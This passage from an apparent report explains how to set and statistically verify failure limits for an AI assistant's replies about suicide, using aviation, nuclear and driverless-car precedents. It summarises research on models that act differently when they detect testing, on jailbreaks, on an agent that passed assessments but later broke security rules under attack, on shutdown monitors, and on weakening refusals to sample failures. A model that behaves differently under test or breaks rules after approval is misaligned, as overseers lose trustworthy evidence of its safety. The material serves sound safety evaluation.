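A large service can also fail everywhere at once. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among the ways a model could do severe or catastrophic harm. If a faulty update made the example assistant fail on every message about suicide for one day, it would produce about 714,000 failures, almost as many as it normally produces in three years. Ten smaller services with different models would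 be unlikely to break on the same day. Nuclear regulators treat large accidents separately for a related reason, and ONR has separate targets for accidents that could kill 100 or more people.

Aviation limits the number of catastrophic failures as well as their rate. No such failure should happen in the life of all airplanes of one type. Suppose a popular type has 5,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Together they fly 450 million hours, and a failure with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour has a 36% chance of happening at least once. A type with more airplanes needs a lower rate to meet the same limit.

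HSE tried limiting the total risk from a whole industry. The 1988 edition of its report suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for an entire program of modern reactors. By 1992, HSE had gone back to a limit for each plant, because nobody knew how many reactors there would be or how safe future designs would be, and companies would propose them one at a time. A regulator would have the same trouble dividing a national allowance of failures among AI developers.

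It makes sense to use both rate limits and yearly caps on the number of failures. The same rate limit should apply to every service, because someone in crisis deserves the same protection on a small service as on a large one. For the gravest failures, a large developer should also have a yearly cap that doesn't rise automatically as it gains users. A rate limit is enough for minor failures, and ALARP already requires more of a company that can spread the cost of a fix over more users.

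### Zero tolerance

Many people would not accept any replies that describe a method of suicide, especially to children. They would see a limit of 26 a year as permission for 26 such replies. British policy on children's safety has sometimes been close to this view. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, the government began licensing adventure activities even though, as HSE notes, the historic risk of death was low.

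No test can show that a failure rate is zero. Even an assistant that turned away everyone who mentioned suicide would miss some messages where the subject is not obvious. A company that announces zero tolerance and releases its assistant anyway has accepted some rate of failure without saying what it is.

Parts of the idea are still practical. A developer can investigate every critical failure it finds and never knowingly leave one unfixed. It can also borrow aviation's rule about single faults, so that a dangerous reply reaches a user only if two safeguards fail. If the example assistant's model describes a suicide method in 1 of every 100,000 replies about suicide, and a checker misses 1 in 100 of those, users see a method in 1 of every 10 million such replies. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently. A checker built from the same model may overlook the same unusual phrasing,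 and in the worst case it catches none of the dangerous replies.

### Comparing the assistant with people, or with nothing

Another way to set a limit is to require the machine to do better than whatever it replaces. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the best evidence of such an improvement. According to the company's own comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

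In November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had driven into a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

The ban is consistent with the safety record, because an average over all roads is weak evidence about one rare situation. A car that ignores a police roadblock could cause a much worse crash than any in the data. Several cars also made the same mistake, as copies of one system tend to do. The state restricted the cars only where they had gone wrong, which is a sensible way to treat a product that is better than people on average but worse at particular things.

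A comparison like Waymo's is much harder to make for an assistant. Police and insurers record human crashes, which researchers can divide by miles driven, but nobody records how often friends, websites or tired doctors respond badly to a suicidal person. The right comparison is also unclear. The example assistant might do worse than a trained crisis counselor but better than a web search, and some of its users would otherwise have talked to no one.

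Showing that an assistant prevents more deaths than it causes would not determine its failure limit. Suppose the example assistant's failures lead to 2.6 deaths a year, as in the liability calculation, and one acceptable response in 10 million prevents a death. Its roughly 260 million acceptable responses a year would then prevent 26 deaths, ten times as many as its failures cause. That would be a strong reason to keep the assistant available, but the developer should still prevent the 2.6 deaths if it could do so cheaply.

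### A limit for the example assistant

The following calculation sets a limit for the example assistant's critical failures, which happen 50 times a week. All the assumptions about deaths are invented, so a real developer could reuse the steps but not the resulting limit.

**Severity class.** One reply that describes a method of suicide could contribute to one death, which puts it in aviation's hazardous class. A faulty update that sent such replies to thousands of people would be in the catastrophic class. The developer also has to estimate how often such a reply leads to a death that an acceptable reply would have prevented. If the 2,600 critical failures account for all of the 2.6 deaths a year, the chance that a critical failure leads to a death is 1 in 1,000.

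The developer has to decide how many critical failures a year are tolerable, because no formula supplies the number. For example, it might consult clinicians, users, bereaved families and a regulator, and settle on a limit of one expected death every four years. If there is one death per 1,000 critical failures, that limit allows 250 critical failures a year.

The assistant gets 260 million messages a year about suicide or self-harm. Dividing that number by 250 gives a limit on the conditional rate of about 1 failure per 1 million of these messages.

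**The most exposed users.** Someone who sends 50 messages a week about suicide sends 2,600 a year. At a limit of 1 critical failure in 1 million messages, this user has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting one within the year. Such a person is probably more vulnerable than most, so suppose that 1 critical failure in 100 would lead to their death, rather than 1 in 1,000. Their yearly risk of dying because of the assistant is then about 1 in 40,000. That is below HSE's maximum of 1 in 10,000 but above its benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. To meet the benchmark, the developer has to tighten the limit to 1 in 2.6 million, or 100 failures a year across all users.

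In this case, protecting the individual requires a stricter limit than the yearly count does. The yearly count would require the stricter limit only above about 1.25 billion weekly users. The check also assumes that failures are spread randomly across users. If the assistant reliably fails people who write in a certain dialect or slang, their risk could be far higher, so the developer should check such groups separately.

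The limit needs a margin for uncertainty because graders will miss some failures, test conversations will differ from real ones, and the model may get worse after an update. If the developer divides the limit by about four to allow for this, it becomes 1 in 10 million, or 26 failures a year. The guesses about deaths could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which this margin would not cover, so the developer should publish them along with the limit and revise both as evidence comes in. Confirming such a low rate by testing alone would take about 30 million test messages without a failure.

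For the less severe failures, the developer could copy aviation and relax the limit a hundredfold at each step.

| Grade | Limit, per message about suicide or self-harm | Failures allowed a year | Failures a year now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: describes a method of suicide | 1 in 10 million | 26 | 2,600 |
| Serious: overlooks a clear statement of intent | 1 in 100,000 | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| Minor: omits a crisis line | 1 in 1,000 | 260,000 | 231,400 |

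The example assistant would have to cut its critical failures a hundredfold and its serious ones tenfold. It already meets the limit for minor failures, but under ALARP it would still have to add the missing crisis lines if doing so took little effort. The hundredfold steps between limits are only a convention. If overlooking a statement of intent is a tenth as dangerous as describing a method, rather than a hundredth, the limit for serious failures should be ten times stricter.

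An assistant could easily meet the critical limit by refusing to discuss suicide at all, so the developer also needs a limit on needless refusals. Even at a rate of 1 in 100, the assistant would needlessly turn people away 50,000 times a week.

### One failure, judged five ways

The table below applies the reasoning of drug regulators, courts and safety engineers to the example assistant's current 2,600 critical failures a year. It uses the same invented assumptions as before, which are 2.6 deaths a year, a loss of $10 million per death, and a 1 in 100 chance that a critical failure kills one of the most exposed users.

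| Approach | What decides the question | Result for the example assistant | What the developer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulation | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms for the intended users, given the alternatives | Undecided, though restrictions and close monitoring would be likely conditions of approval | How many people the acceptable replies help |
| Liability for negligence | Whether a fix costs less than the loss it prevents | The developer must adopt any fix that would stop all the critical failures for less than $26 million a year | What each fix costs, including helpful replies lost |
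| Liability for a manufacturing defect | Whether the reply departs from the intended design | If courts accept this theory, the developer owes about $26 million a year, however low the rate | Whether a court would treat a stray reply as a manufacturing defect |
| Aviation engineering | How severe the effect is, and whether one fault can cause it | The assistant needs a second safeguard and a much stricter limit than for lesser failures | Whether the two safeguards fail independently |
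| British nuclear regulation | The yearly risk to the most exposed person, then ALARP | Intolerable, because that person's risk is about 1 in 3,800 and the maximum is 1 in 10,000 | How often a critical failure leads to a death |

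## How many tests it takes to show that a rate is low

A short calculation gives the 30 million failure-free test messages needed to confirm the example assistant's strictest limit and the much smaller numbers needed for the looser ones.

### The rule of three

An assistant that fails each test independently with the same probability *p* passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a run with no failures, the developer looks for the value of *p* that would make such a clean run just barely believable. By convention, that means a 5% chance:

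(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. For 3,000 clean tests, it gives the 95% upper confidence bound of about 1 in 1,000 mentioned earlier. Halving that bound takes twice as many tests. The rule is slightly too cautious for very small samples. After ten clean tests, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%.

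The 95% means that an assistant whose true rate is at or above the limit will pass the test by luck at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular assistant is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the assistant was to be safe before the test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound stays at zero until a harmful output turns up, so after a clean run the true rate could be just under the upper bound or a thousand times lower.

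### What happens when a failure appears

If the tests turn up *k* failures, the developer can use the *Clopper-Pearson bound*. This is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures in *n* tests is exactly 5%:

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* tests fail. With *k* = 0, the equation reduces to the earlier one. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to test control software from outside suppliers, instead of the more familiar bell-curve formulas, which badly understate the uncertainty when a rate is close to zero.

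| Limit to confirm at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |
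| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

Allowing a single failure raises the number of tests needed by more than half. A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest tests, but it rejects many good assistants. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the assistant's true rate is 1 in 10,000. The assistant has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the developer instead runs 6,300 tests and allows two failures, the chance of passing is 97%.

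The developer has to choose the plan before seeing any results. Suppose it intends to run 3,000 tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 4,700, hoping to see no more. An assistant exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. Further extensions would raise it again. Some statistical methods stay valid whenever the tester stops. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses one of them and reports that they increase the number of tests only by a small factor.

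### Testing the example assistant

Confirming a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 among messages about suicide or self-harm takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Only 0.05% of all messages concern these subjects, so the equivalent rate across all messages is 1 in 2 million, which takes about 6 million tests to confirm. In a random sample of that size, only about 3,000 messages would concern suicide or self-harm, and the rest can't produce this kind of failure. Testing only the relevant messages therefore provides roughly the same evidence with 1/2,000 as many tests.

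Testing only the relevant messages reduces the number of tests if the developer can pick those messages out. Suppose its software misses a tenth of them, perhaps because those users hint at suicide without mentioning it, and the assistant fails on 1 in 100 of the ones it misses. Those 500,000 messages a week would produce 5,000 failures, more than the total the developer tested for. Converting the result to a failure rate for all messages also depends on the estimate that 0.05% of messages are relevant. If the real share were 0.1%, the overall failure rate would be twice as high as the developer thought.

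Showing that the rate of serious failures is within the limit of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests with no failures. For critical failures it takes 30 million, which is about as many messages on the subject as the example assistant gets in six weeks of ordinary use.

The limit for minor failures is the loosest, at 1 in 1,000, but the assistant's true rate in this example is only slightly lower, at about 1 in 1,100. The assistant has only a 7% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a minor failure. The developer would need to grade more than 200,000 responses to have even a 50% chance of showing that the rate is below the limit. The number of tests required depends on both the limit and how far the true rate is below it, so certifying an assistant that barely complies takes a very large number of tests.

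### How much a clean result should reassure anyone

Many developers test their models on published collections of harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight collections that people cite as evidence of safety and calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would get a clean result by luck, which Kaur calls *false certification*. The failure rates in the table are assumed, not measured from any model.

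| Collection | Prompts | Chance of no failures at a true rate of 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | Under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

These collections are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would usually pass the two smaller ones, and a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would nearly always pass them.

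Kaur then asks how far a result should change someone's mind. The method is to compare the possibility that the model fails at some worrying rate with the possibility that it fails half as often. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under the first possibility divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the earlier odds that the worrying rate is the true one by this ratio gives the new odds. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the chances of no failures in 520 prompts are 59.4% and 77.1%, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher rate at 44%, only slightly below the 50% they started with.

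The table below converts Kaur's results into the same form. In each row, the reader starts out thinking that the higher rate and half that rate are equally likely.

| Higher rate | Chance it is the true one after no failures in 520 tests | After one failure in 520 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 67% |

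For rare failures, a clean result barely changes the reader's estimate of the rate, while one failure changes it noticeably. The two carry equal weight at a rate of about 1 in 750. At higher rates the clean result is stronger evidence, and Kaur calculates that at 1 in 100 it carries 1.4 times as much weight as a single failure. At that rate both results favor the lower rate, so a clean result does not cancel out a failure. A model that failed 1 time in 100 would be expected to fail about five times in 520 tests, so even one failure suggests that the lower rate is the true one.

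A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the dangerous response, a possibility that no number of clean tests can rule out.

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the most that one result could move the odds within a given budget. With 100,000 independent tests, a clean result can halve the odds of the worrying rate only if that rate is above about 1 in 72,000. The example assistant's limit for critical failures is about 140 times lower than that. Kaur assumes the budget of 100,000 tests, and a richer developer could run more, but halving the odds is also a low standard.

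Showing that a new model is better than an old one takes more tests than showing that either is below a limit. Kaur finds that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A developer that announces it has halved a rare kind of failure should therefore say how many tests it ran on each version.

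### Airplane software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers would have to wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

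Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could save time by recording how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs and projecting the trend forward. Using data from six programs, they found that it would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find just the last bug that had to be removed.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests. A system that needs to respond only once a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days. Assistants partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for real users to write. If each response takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies could produce 30 million responses in a little over eight hours.

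Computing time is then no longer the main obstacle. Someone still has to write 30 million realistic tests and decide which responses failed. Grading errors, which a later section covers, matter more as the limit gets lower. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed a similar change for conventional software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, so the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers could be trusted.

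Cars can't be copied as easily as AI assistants. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it was below a limit, would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars cause no more injuries than human drivers.

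*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such estimates for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That objection doesn't apply to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the same equation as the rule of three. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that they were asking how to prove a car safe before its mass release, which is different from judging one already in wide use. Wide use produces evidence much faster, but by then the public is taking the risk.

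### What earlier evidence can add

The calculations so far have ignored what the developer knew before the test. *Bayesian* statistics uses that knowledge. The tester starts with a *prior*, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, first worked out the odds for a tester with no prior knowledge. After a period without failures, the system has an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. The example assistant receives 3,000 messages about suicide or self-harm in about six minutes. A tester who knew only that it had no failures in 3,000 tests should therefore give even odds that it would first fail within six minutes of full release. With no failures in 30 million tests, there would be even odds of a first failure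 within six weeks.

Prior knowledge can lower the bound. In the simplest case of Littlewood and Strigini's model, it counts as *b* additional clean tests, so the bound after *n* clean tests is 3/(*b* + *n*). Suppose the example developer has tested earlier models extensively and decides that this experience counts as 27,000 clean tests. After 3,000 clean tests of the new model, the bound is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 without the prior.

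The objection is that nine-tenths of this confidence comes from a judgment the developer made before testing the new model. If that model differs from its predecessors in an important way, the 27,000 may be worth almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini show that this problem is severe when the rate is very low. Someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but tests it for only a thousand, must have given it roughly those odds before the test.

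A good record of past releases is only limited evidence that the next model will meet its limits. If a developer's methods have succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about them, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten models that all met a limit, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11 in 12. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the next model will meet a limit on failures involving suicide methods, because there is still a 1 in 12 chance that it won't.

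Ignoring earlier evidence altogether would be wasteful, though, and Kaur shows how a regulator could use it openly. The regulator decides how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and states how likely it thought the model was to be unsafe before the test. The table treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and again compares a worrying rate with half that rate.

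| Worrying rate | Clean tests needed, starting from even odds | Clean tests needed, starting at 10 to 1 in favor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,049 |

The more trusting regulator needs half as many tests. A developer and a regulator will often start with different odds that the failure rate is low, so the developer should publish its raw test results separately from its conclusion so that others can apply their own odds to them.

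### Tests that resemble each other

These numbers all assume that the tests are independent, but in real collections they rarely are. Test writers often start with a few hundred situations and reword each one several times. If the example developer wrote 300 situations in ten versions each, and the assistant always passed all ten versions of a situation or failed all ten, the 3,000 tests would provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the bound would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

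The versions are usually only partly alike. Statisticians estimate the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With ten tests in a group and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 3,000 tests are worth about 1,600 independent ones. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends calculating a bound with a model that represents the groups directly.

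Grouping responses by prompt can obscure how often a model fails, as in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an earlier model. Kaur notes that Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, but readers can calculate only the failure rate per prompt because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses failed.

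Testers can avoid part of the problem of related mistakes by counting a larger unit as one test. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could follow records of about 43,700 events each. It counted each record as one test, which the model failed if it made any mistake, so it didn't matter whether mistakes within a record were related. An assistant's developer could likewise count a 40-message conversation as one test instead of 40.

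### Tests that differ from real conversations

A clean result applies only to the kinds of conversation the developer tested. Suppose 1% of the example assistant's real messages about suicide use slang that appears in none of its tests, and the assistant fails on all of them. Its conditional failure rate is then at least 1 in 100, but it could still pass all of its tests, whether there are 3,000 or 3 million.

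Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That may be reasonable for collections that imitate people trying to misuse a model, but most real users aren't doing that, so a failure rate on AdvBench is a poor guide to the rate for ordinary users. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, in which case even realistic-looking tests would be weaker evidence than the same number of real queries.

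### Models that change after the test

Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair to conventional software can make the software worse by any amount, and that testing can rule this out only by running the repaired version for a long time. Retraining a language model can similarly change its answers on subjects the developer wasn't trying to affect.

The developer also needs new tests after each repair. If it trains the assistant on the prompts it failed and then runs the same 3,000 tests again, a clean result may show only that the assistant has learned those prompts. Even with new tests, repeated attempts raise the chance that a version will pass by luck. If the developer tries up to ten versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and releases the first to get through 3,000 new tests without a failure, there is a 40% chance that one will pass.

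### Users who adapt

A new jailbreak can make a test result out of date overnight, even if the test was run honestly and analyzed correctly. If a jailbreak appeared in 10,000 messages a week and got the example assistant to describe a suicide method half the time, the assistant would have 5,000 critical failures a week, against a limit of 26 a year.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a general version of this point for an attacker who does nothing until a system has passed its tests and then begins to interfere. If the attacker can tell when the system has passed, and nobody inspects it or can withdraw its approval afterward, a stricter test doesn't help. The expected number of extra failures grows in proportion to how much people use the system after approval.

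Singh also ran experiments with an AI agent at a simulated bank. The agent passed all 48 assessments. Afterward it broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks when an attacker interfered, and in none of 191 when nobody did. In another experiment, a monitor that could permanently shut the agent down cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks. Part of that drop came from the agent doing less work, because it completed only about half of its tasks before the monitor stopped it. Among the tasks it completed, the share with violations fell from about 50% to 31%.

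Most users in distress are not attackers, and Singh's worst case requires someone deliberately waiting for approval. But a developer can't know in advance how users will change their behavior, so it has to keep measuring failures after release, however good its test results were.

### Zeros without denominators

A report of no failures is useful only if it also gives the number of tests. Singh looked for claims of zero or near-zero results in documents that eight AI developers published between January 2025 and August 2026, and selected one claim from each developer where possible. Three of the claims gave the number of tests. All three concerned potentially dangerous skills, so it was reassuring when a model did not succeed. OpenAI reported that o3-mini succeeded in none of 10 attempts at one task, Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on none of 4 tasks, and Google DeepMind that Gemini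 2.5 Pro succeeded on none of 13 challenges. However, o3-mini's 10 unsuccessful attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26% on that task.

The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator, and Singh found no suitable claim from Mistral. The developers may have given denominators elsewhere, and one claim per company is too few to judge its reporting in general.

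Microsoft's claim is the closest to the example assistant's problem. Its report on Phi-4-Mini, a small language model, gave a defect rate of 0% for self-harm. If that figure came from 100 independent tests, the true rate could be as high as 3%; if it came from 10,000, the true rate would be below about 1 in 3,300. If Microsoft rounded to the nearest whole percentage, there may have been some failures, since 4 failures in 1,000 tests would round to 0%.

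## Estimating failures too rare to count directly

Few developers will run and grade 30 million tests for one kind of failure. Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate very low rates from a few thousand responses. An ordinary test records only whether a response failed. But a language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A tester who can see those probabilities can also tell how close a safe response came to being dangerous.

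### One prompt, many answers

Because replies are partly random, the same prompt can pass on one try and fail on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024. With three responses per prompt, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures. Broadwater then drew up to 100 responses per prompt, and many prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures. Models with similar scores on the three-response test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Failures were intermittent even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token.

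In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave only its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The 74% and 17.9% are shares of requests, and a request counts even if only one of its 10,000 responses was harmful.

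Sampling one random response per prompt still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate if there are enough prompts, because the first response to a prompt is as likely to fail as the hundredth. But one response can't show whether a prompt never produces failures or produces them 1 time in 50.

A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a response to it fails. The average of this probability over all the prompts users send about suicide or self-harm equals the example assistant's conditional failure rate per message.

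### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer may see no failures in 1,000 tests, yet some of its prompts came closer to failing than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the closest calls to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be among many more. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt.
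2. Convert each one to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, *ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, which produces a straight line.

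Suppose the example developer tests 1,000 prompts about suicide. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
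|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Fails 1 time in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 2.56 | 1 in 360 |
| 1 million | 2.05 | 1 in 110 |
| 5 million (one week of messages) | 1.75 | 1 in 57 |

The first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts. The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen elicitation probability. The line and the measured values for ordinary prompts together give the chance of at least one failure in *n* messages.

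To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured how likely two Claude models, and the base models behind them, were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error fell to a factor of between 16 and 29. Because 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority of very large misses accounts for much of the average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

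The sentence was only a proxy for dangerous instructions, which a model can word in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which a later prompt succeeded more than half the time but no test prompt had.

None of these forecasts reached more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. One week of the example assistant's messages about suicide is 5,000 times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, and a year of them is 5.4 orders of magnitude larger. The last row of the table is therefore outside the range anyone has checked.

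### What later work confirmed and corrected

Angell and colleagues found that measurements on 30% of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This is mild support for the forecasting method, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same requests. They also estimated the chance of any harmful response, instead of the chance of a single harmful sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to make such estimates for the forecast.

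The main correction came in May 2026, when Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A response counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example that Schwarzer and Niekum picked to show a large error.

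They trace the errors to three causes. Chance tends to make the forecast slightly too high when the line is perfectly straight. A line that bends beyond the tested range can push the forecast either way. A rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set always makes the forecast too low. Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages about suicide mixes two languages in a way that makes the example assistant fail every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these messages, in which case the forecast would leave out the 500 failures they cause each week.

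Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its worst cases fall on the forecast line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. However, the training needs very large sets of prompts, which the forecast was meant to avoid. They also warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

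### Sampling from a less safe model

*Importance sampling* makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. The tester builds a deliberately less safe version of the model, collects its failures and gives each one a weight. The weight is a likelihood ratio, here the response's probability under the released model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. With *k* responses from the unsafe version, the estimated failure rate for the prompt is

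(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if response *x* fails and 0 if it passes, and *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is its weight.

Suppose there are only two dangerous answers to a prompt, and the tester draws 1,000 responses from the unsafe version.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the released model | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability under the unsafe version | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
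| Weight | 1/10,000 | 1/2,000 |
| Expected number in 1,000 draws | 100 | 20 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The total is 2 in 100,000, which is correct. Direct sampling would need 50,000 responses to produce even one failure on average.

Angell and colleagues make a model less safe by weakening the pattern of internal activity that accompanies its refusals. They then blend the result with the original model, which brings the two closer and makes the weights on the sampled responses steadier. On five small open models, estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

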